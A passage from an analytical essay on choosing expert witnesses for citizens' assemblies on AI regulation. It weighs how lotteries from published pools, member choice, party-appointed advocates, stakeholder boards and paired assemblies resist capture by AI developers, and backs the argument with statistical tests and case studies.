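| Tied experts added | Tied experts in the pool | Average number on the panel | Chance of four or more |
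|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 40 | 2 | 8.9% |
| 5 | 15 of 45 | 2.7 | 24.1% |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 3.2 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 30 of 60 | 4 | 64.7% |

The company has to recruit 20 qualified people to gain two extra witnesses on average, or ten recruits for each. An organiser who chose the panel by hand could gain the same two with two invitations, and could fill all eight places the same way. The tilted pool would produce a panel of only tied experts about once in 440 draws. About one time in eight, it would produce two tied experts or fewer, and the company would have gained nothing by recruiting.

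Capturing the pool is much easier if the compiler cooperates. If the compiler replaced 10 experts without ties with 10 who have them, 20 of the 40 experts in the pool would have ties. That also gives an average of four tied experts on the panel, and a 65.3 per cent chance of at least four. The compiler could even do without recruits by excluding 20 of the 30 experts who have no ties, for example by requiring experience that few people get outside the industry. The 10 tied experts would then make up half of a pool of 20, with a 67.5 per cent chance of taking at least four places.

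The recruits also have more effect if the pool is permanent. An organiser who hand-picks friendly witnesses has to do it again for every assembly. Twenty names added once to a standing pool would supply about two extra tied witnesses for each of ten assemblies, or about 20 in all, as long as they stayed on the list.

Capturing the pool can be easier or harder to spot than hand-picking witnesses, depending on what the organiser publishes. A hand-picked panel in which four of the eight witnesses have ties would not look odd, and the public would never see who else the organiser had considered. If the organiser publishes a pool in which 30 of the 60 experts have ties, critics can object before anyone has spoken. If it keeps the pool secret, the lottery is worse than an open choice, because the organiser can truthfully say that it did not choose the witnesses.

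### Counting the pool before the draw

The best reply to the concealment objection is therefore that outsiders can count the declared ties in a published pool and challenge the list before the draw.

*Castaneda* contains a simple test for such a count. If a selection were random, the expected number of people from a group would be *np*, where *n* is the number of people selected and *p* is the group's share of the population. Chance would move the result up or down, typically by about one standard deviation:

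√(*np*(1 − *p*))

For the 870 people summoned in Hidalgo County, the expected number of Mexican-Americans was about 688, with a standard deviation of about 12. The actual number was 339, which is 29 standard deviations below that. The Supreme Court noted that social scientists become suspicious at two or three, and put the probability of such a large gap arising by chance at less than 1 in 10^140.

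Suppose outsiders agree that a quarter of the experts on AI safety testing have developer ties. A pool of 60 should then contain about 15 tied experts, with a standard deviation of 3.4. The pool with 20 recruits has 30, which is 4.5 standard deviations too many. A panel of eight with four tied experts instead of the expected two would be only 1.6 standard deviations above expectation. So a lottery from a published pool gives critics better evidence of bias than a hand-picked panel does, because they can count 60 names instead of eight.

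A smaller bias in the pool could still go undetected. With 10 recruits, the number of tied experts in the pool is 2.4 standard deviations above the expected number, but with five it is only 1.3 above. Even so, those five recruits nearly triple the chance that tied experts take at least half the places on the panel.

An unusual count does not prove that a compiler cheated, since an honest compiler chooses people for competence, not at random. The Supreme Court treated the statistics and the commissioners' wide discretion together as a reason to make the State explain itself. Texas called the judge who had appointed the commissioners to testify, but not the commissioners, who were the only people who could say how they had made the list.

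An organiser could borrow this rule. If the count exceeded an agreed limit, the compiler would have to publicly justify it or reopen the call for experts. Someone else should decide whether the reasons are good enough. Partida waited five years for the Supreme Court's ruling, so it would help to settle any challenge before the draw.

A stratified draw protects better against recruits who admit their ties. If two of the eight places are for experts with ties, a company can add 20 or 200 of them to the pool and the panel will still have two, because the recruits would only compete with one another for those places.

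### What a count can miss

A test like the one in *Castaneda* needs a benchmark, which people can dispute. Texas argued that education explained the gap, and among adults over 25 with some schooling the Mexican-American share was only 65 per cent. Over the full 11 years, using that figure made no practical difference, as the odds against the gap arising by chance were still more than 10⁵⁰ to one. The benchmark mattered more for the list for Partida's own grand jury, where 10 of the 20 people had Spanish surnames. That is 3.2 standard deviations too few if the benchmark is 79.1 per cent, but only 1.4 if it is 65 per cent.

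The benchmark for the COVID-19 panel is even less certain. The panel's critics guessed that fewer than one in a hundred of the scientists who had published on the disease belonged to the main groups advocating elimination. By that standard, a core group of 40 should have had at most one such member. But if the right comparison were scientists who take part in public debates about health policy, and a fifth of them belonged to those groups, the expected number would be eight. The actual 14 would then be 2.4 standard deviations too many, still suspicious but much less extreme. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of AI experts with developer ties, so a company could claim that 30 out of 60 reflects the field.

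Undeclared ties are a more serious problem, especially for a stratified draw. Suppose a company recruits 20 sympathetic researchers who have no declared ties, and the compiler groups them with the 30 experts who have no ties. Six of the eight places go to this group of 50, so the recruits get 2.4 places on average. With the two places reserved for tied experts, the company would have an average of 4.4 friendly witnesses, slightly more than in a simple draw from the openly tilted pool. The published count would show 10 tied experts out of 60, which looks better than before.

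Critics of the COVID-19 panel could find undisclosed advocates because the advocates had signed public letters. A research grant or a promise of future work may leave no public record. Some places publish databases of industry payments to doctors. Similar records of AI companies' grants and consultancies would make it easier to check a pool, but they would not identify people who agree with a company without being paid.

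Panellists can share assumptions even when all their ties are on record. Adjibi and colleagues looked up the 20 most active panellists at each domain-name service and identified 46 intellectual property lawyers. Eighteen of them belonged to firms that had represented complainants in a total of 2,925 disputes. Only nine disputes involved one of these panellists ruling on a complaint from a company that later became a client of the panellist's firm. A check for direct conflicts would therefore find very few. Yet lawyers who work on trademarks every day may well share a view of what counts as abuse, whichever clients they have.

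In the same way, a pool of AI researchers with no ties to developers might all assume that more capable systems are coming and will be worth the risk. Organisers could look for this by asking everyone in the pool a few questions about the assembly's topic and publishing the aggregate answers before the draw. Outsiders would then at least see if, for example, 55 out of 60 experts opposed compulsory safety tests. But they would have trouble saying what the right number was, and candidates might soften their answers to look more neutral.

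Counting the wrong thing can make a captured pool look fair. In Florence, the number of families in office was a natural measure of fairness, and the Medici did well on it. They brought in many families that had never held office, and the concentration of power stayed the same or fell slightly. The problem was visible only in the record of factions. Similarly, the compiler of an AI pool could list experts from 40 universities in 20 countries whose departments all depended on the same three companies.

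Most of these tests need more data than a mini-public produces. Belloc and colleagues had more than 34,000 draws, and Geist had thousands of decisions. In the Fourth Circuit case *Moultrie v. Martin* (1982), a defendant asked the court to focus on the 1977 grand jury, from the only year when all three commissioners he complained about served together. The court declined because the Supreme Court requires evidence over a significant period.

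Critics of a single AI assembly would be in Moultrie's position, with only one compiler, one pool and eight witnesses to examine. A standing pool used for several assemblies would give them more data. If a quarter of the field had developer ties, ten panels of eight should include about 20 tied witnesses, and a total of 30 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above that. But critics would have this evidence only after ten assemblies had made their recommendations.

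## Other safeguards, and the influence that no draw reaches

An organiser who draws every expert witness and facilitator by lot from a fair pool still writes the question, commissions the briefing pack, sets the timetable, decides how long and in what order people speak, and hires whoever drafts the report. Any of these decisions can change what an assembly recommends. Other safeguards cover some of them, and several of these safeguards are also alternatives to drawing witnesses by lot.

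### What the organiser still decides

The way someone presents an issue, which researchers call its "frame", suggests what the issue is about, which options exist and which facts count. In an example from *Framing and Deliberation*, people who hear a speaker discuss a planned rally in terms of free speech may support it, while people who hear about public safety oppose it. Most framing experiments give people a single frame and don't let them talk to anyone before they answer. The study's subtitle, "How Citizens' Conversations Limit Elite Influence", offers some hope for assemblies. But conversation probably helps most when someone in the group sees the issue differently, and members who have all read the same briefing pack may see it the same way.

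The question put to a jury can limit its answers before any witness speaks. In February 2019, two citizens' juries of 18 people each, in Manchester and Coventry, considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this made the systems less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes the three systems the jurors could choose from. One gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert, another gave a partial explanation and was as accurate as the expert, and the third gave no explanation but was more accurate than the expert. For diagnosing strokes, 31 of the 36 jurors chose the most accurate system, but only eight did so for criminal justice.

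The organisers had set the accuracy levels to give jurors clear choices, not necessarily to match real systems. The bodies that commissioned the juries had helped develop the scenarios. No juror could vote for a system that was both highly accurate and fully explained. This design is a reasonable way to study a trade-off, but a developer opposed to a legal duty to explain could cite the stroke result as if the public had rejected explanations.

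A briefing pack can steer members even if it lists arguments for and against every option. Barisione's *Framing a Deliberation* (2012) examines a 2007 deliberative poll that brought 367 people from 27 European countries to Brussels. Opposition to raising the retirement age fell from 66 to 42 per cent, the largest change of opinion in the poll. Good arguments may have persuaded people, but Barisione thinks the institutional setting and the choice of options had already presented pensions as a problem that needed reform. Only a purpose-built experiment could separate the two explanations. Barisione adds that a frame can influence members without their noticing it or the organiser intending it.

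The frame also affects who seems to be an expert, as Blue and Dale (2016) write in *Framing and power in public deliberation with climate change*. They helped to run two climate panels in Alberta, Canada, one on energy and cutting emissions and the other on water and adapting to a changing climate. An organiser compiling a pool for the energy panel might never have thought to invite a hydrologist.

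Organisers can remove witnesses altogether by shortening the timetable. In the American Citizens' Initiative Review, about 20 voters examine a ballot measure and write a page of advice for other voters. In 2014 its organisers cut the meetings from five days to four and dropped most of the neutral background witnesses. *Empowering Voters through Better Information* (Gastil, Knobloch and Richards, 2015) found that the discussions remained good, despite some disruption from the changes. The organisers could have made the same cut even if they had drawn those witnesses by lot.

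The speaking order can be left to chance, for example by tossing a coin to decide which side starts and then alternating, but the wording of the report can't. *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* (Tully, Bozentko and colleagues, 2018) describes two juries of 17 that considered whether England's health service should combine patients' records for uses such as research. One jury voted only nine to eight to give patients any choice. All 17 then had to say whether patients should opt in or opt out, and 16 preferred opting out. A report that gave only the last vote would suggest almost unanimous support for giving patients a choice, which eight members had just voted against. The facilitator reduced this risk by editing the report on a screen in front of the jurors, so that they could object to the wording.

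### Witnesses chosen by the members

The organiser has less control if the members pick their own witnesses. Carson and Schecter give three reasons not to let decision makers choose them: decision makers may not know what the members need, their contacts may not cover every view, and the public may suspect them of rigging the list even when they try to be fair. Expert committees can also miss things. At a 1999 Australian conference on genetically modified food, the citizens asked for an ethicist, which the steering committee had not thought to provide.

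Members find it harder to choose a whole panel than to spot a gap in one. At a jury on nuclear waste and fuel in South Australia, more than 300 people took part in a "lengthy, somewhat-chaotic session" to rank the experts they wanted to hear. Carson and Schecter also warn that members may ask for celebrities, who are rarely available, or for people who confirm what they already think. Members who choose early don't yet know what they are missing, but experts invited late may be unable to come. The most famous people in AI include the heads of the largest developers, so members might choose more witnesses with developer ties than a lottery would.

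Supporters of selection by lot disagree about whether members can choose experts well. The blog post *Austria's Climate Citizen Council* criticised an Austrian minister for letting two climate activists select the scientists for a climate assembly. Its author, who signs as Hubertus, would have experts apply with a short video and state which side they are on, and let the members vote. In the comments, Alex Kovner, who designs systems of government that use citizen juries, replied that juries are valuable because most jurors have no fixed view, but that such people seldom know whom to ask. Keith Sutherland, a political theorist who works with Kovner, expected the choice to pass to staff, lobbyists or the few members with contacts.

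Another commenter suggested a separate mini-public that would write the selection rules for later assemblies without knowing their topics. Like the veterans in Guerrero's oversight assembly, its members would not be choosing witnesses for their own decision. Because they couldn't tell which side a rule would favour, they would have a reason to make it fair. Sutherland doubted that they could plan for topics they knew nothing about.

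### Advocates who question each other

Sutherland and Kovner would give up looking for neutral experts. Sutherland (2021) draws on the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, who argue that people are better at finding flaws in other people's reasons than in their own. Sutherland concludes that advocates should make the arguments and a jury that has not taken part in the debate should judge them. Kovner regards every expert as a kind of advocate, because training gives people biases along with knowledge.

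Somebody still has to appoint the advocates. Kovner would give this role to "superminorities", groups of legislators well short of a majority but large enough to have a right of their own. Kovner (2021) developed the idea as a way for parliaments to put several competing proposals to a jury. In the discussion of the Austrian assembly, Kovner proposed that any group with just over a quarter of the seats could appoint witnesses, and that every such group would have the same rights.

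Austria's lower house had 183 seats, so a group needed 46. The People's Party had 71 and qualified alone. The Social Democrats had 40, the Freedom Party 30, the Greens 26 and the liberal NEOS 15, and there was one independent. If the Social Democrats and Greens formed a group, the Freedom Party and NEOS would have 45 seats, one short, and would need the independent. If those three failed to agree, members would hear from only two groups. Kovner suggested lowering the threshold to just over a fifth in that case, which would let the Social Democrats qualify alone, but not the Freedom Party.

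The organiser has no say in this list, which is its main advantage over a vetted pool. But commenters raised several objections:

- Expertise does not divide along party lines, and a party could appoint someone who denies well-established facts. Tobacco companies once profited from obscuring the evidence on cancer. Sutherland replied that jurors would hear both sides and doubted that the tobacco lobby would have convinced them.
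- If four of five witnesses agree, members may dismiss the fifth as an oddball, even if that person has found a real mistake.
- Members may side with whichever witnesses their own party sent. A commenter on *Some Problems of Citizens' Assemblies* (2021) thought that recent voters could not easily set aside their party loyalty, and *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* (2025) makes a similar point about proposals. Sutherland expects lower thresholds to make parties looser and more pragmatic.
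- Elites would control what the jury hears. In a discussion under *Extinction Rebellion claims the Scottish Citizens' Assembly on the climate is rigged* (2020), the reply was that anyone can form a party.

The last reply is weak for a single assembly, because nobody can build a party with a quarter of the seats in time to appoint a witness. AI companies could also lobby the parties instead of the organiser.

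No one seems to have tried the superminority rule, but the Citizens' Initiative Review provides some evidence about opposed advocates. Its panels prepare questions for speakers for and against a ballot measure, whom they hear over several sessions. Gastil and colleagues graded nine panels held between 2010 and 2014. The most common grade was A- for both the analysis of the issue and the fairness of the process, and B+ for the written advice, which was mostly accurate. They did not compare these panels with panels that heard other kinds of witness. The measure is already on the ballot, so the organiser can't rewrite the question, a protection that AI assemblies usually lack.

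One side can also disrupt the hearing by refusing to appear. Carson and Schecter recount that when an Australian jury considered deposits on drink containers in 2000, the beverage and packaging industry's speakers withdrew at the last moment. To keep the balance, the organisers told the experts who supported deposits to stay away and gave members a library of written information instead. If an AI assembly did the same, a developer could keep its critics from speaking by withdrawing its own speakers.

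### A board that approves the list

A stakeholder board can check the question and the briefing pack as well as the witnesses. The Jefferson Center, the American organisation that developed citizens' juries, uses a committee of four to ten people with different views to advise on the question, the agenda and the choice of witnesses. Barisione points out that this committee can only advise. An organiser can ignore its advice, so a stronger version would require the organiser to get the board's approval before publishing the question or inviting anyone.

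The British juries used small panels of people with no declared stake in the outcome, rather than representatives of rival interests. In the patient records project, three people reviewed the design, the choice of witnesses and many of the documents, and the organisers changed some materials as a result. But one of the three worked for the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, and so did one of the five witnesses. This shows how easily reviewers and witnesses can come from the same few institutions, though it doesn't mean that either person was biased. Despite the review, a few jurors thought some of the witnesses' information was not impartial.

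A board of rival interests would be harder for one institution to dominate. But if every member has a veto, the board may approve only uncontroversial people, which would exclude the industry's sharpest critics and most committed defenders. If a majority decides, whoever appoints the members in the middle controls the list.

### Two assemblies with different witnesses

An organiser could hold two assemblies on the same question, each with its own witnesses, and compare the results. But two groups can differ even when they hear the same witnesses. In the British patient records project, one jury voted 17 to 0 to let the health service create the records and the other voted 13 to 4. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

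The two juries on AI mostly agreed, but they differed on software for recruiting staff. The Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle one. Chance alone would produce such a gap in any one scenario less than 2 per cent of the time. But across four scenarios, the chance of at least one such gap is about 7 per cent, and the two cities may also differ.

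Panels can reach opposite verdicts even when their votes differ only slightly. In 2014, an Oregon panel of the Citizens' Initiative Review voted 11 to 9 against labelling genetically modified food, and a Colorado panel voted 11 to 9 for it. The two measures were not identical, and support differed by only two votes in 20. Even with two assemblies of 100 members, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference in support would be about 14 percentage points at best.

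A larger gap would suggest that the witnesses mattered, but it wouldn't show which set had misled the members. If the organiser drew both sets from one pool, both could share its bias and lead to matching, equally slanted recommendations. The organiser would learn more by letting a developers' association choose the witnesses for one assembly and the industry's critics choose them for the other. If both assemblies still recommended compulsory safety tests, neither side could easily blame the witnesses.

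The organiser could also give each assembly the same witnesses but a differently framed briefing pack. Barisione says this kind of experiment is necessary to separate the effect of a frame from the effect of good arguments.

### Eight witnesses under each method

Suppose a 100-person citizens' assembly on AI needs eight witnesses on compulsory safety tests. As before, a simple draw from a pool of 40 experts, 10 of them tied, gives two tied witnesses on average.

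If the members choose, the result depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose 60 members lean towards compulsory tests and 40 lean against. If each member votes for eight names from their own side, the 60 will fill all eight places. A proportional rule would give them five and the others three.

If three groups of legislators qualify under the superminority rule, they get three, three and two of the eight witness places. If two of those groups favour light regulation, they would appoint five or six of the witnesses, whatever the balance of opinion among specialists.

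If each member of a nine-person stakeholder board may reject two names, three members from industry could together remove six critics from the list. The critics' representatives could do the same to the industry's experts. Two assemblies would need 16 witnesses, which would take about 57 invitations, instead of 29 for one assembly, at the acceptance rate of the Scottish wind farm juries.

| Method | Who could tilt the list | How outsiders would notice | Cost in time and expertise |
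|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from a published pool | The pool compiler | They count declared ties before the draw | Months to compile the pool, and a rare skill may be missing |
| Members choose | Staff who suggest names, or a majority of members | They compare the applicants with the people chosen | About two hours per member, by Hubertus's estimate, and some experts can't come at short notice |
| Superminority advocates | The larger parties and those who lobby them | They can see which group appointed each witness | Little assembly time, but good debaters may replace better-informed people |
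| Stakeholder board | Whoever appoints the board, or members with a veto | They compare the proposed and approved lists, if the board publishes both | Several meetings, and the board may reject strong critics |
| Two assemblies | Whoever chooses each set of witnesses | They compare the recommendations, but can detect only large effects | Twice as many members and witnesses |

A second assembly costs more than a second list of witnesses. The juries on AI paid each member £500 for five days plus £25 for expenses, so another 18 people would cost £9,450 and another 100 would cost £52,500, excluding rooms and facilitators. But much of the planning would serve both assemblies. Tully and colleagues spent nine months developing the question for their two juries, and would have had to develop it even for one jury.

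### Combining the methods

According to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), an advisory group typically picks the first people whom members of a citizens' assembly consult, and the members can then ask for others. An organiser could replace the advisory group's choice with a draw for six of the eight places and let the members fill the other two.

The drawn core would stop the organiser from hand-picking most of the panel, and it would limit the damage if members wanted only witnesses who agreed with them. The members could fill gaps left by the draw. If only four of the 40 experts had tested an advanced AI model, a draw of six would miss all of them about 51 per cent of the time. After the first weekend, members could use one of their places to invite a tester, or someone from outside the pool, such as a trade unionist. So that the invitation doesn't come too late, the organiser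 could pay several likely candidates to keep the last weekend free.

Advocates would also work well alongside specialists chosen by lot. Developers and their critics could each appoint two advocates, and a lottery could choose four specialists to answer factual questions and correct the advocates' mistakes. The specialists would make it harder for a side to obscure well-established evidence, and the advocates could raise objections that the specialists had missed. If one side's advocates withdrew, the organiser could read out their written case and continue the hearing, so that nobody gained by withdrawing.

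Neither combination covers the question or the briefing pack, and a stakeholder board would probably be more useful there than in approving names. Each side could write its own part of the pack and say what it thinks the dispute is about. Barisione argues that members need to see competing frames, not just arguments for and against within one frame, and need a chance to reframe the issue as they go. The organiser could therefore let members amend the question by vote after the first weekend. Members asked to choose between voluntary codes could then add a legal duty to test as an option.
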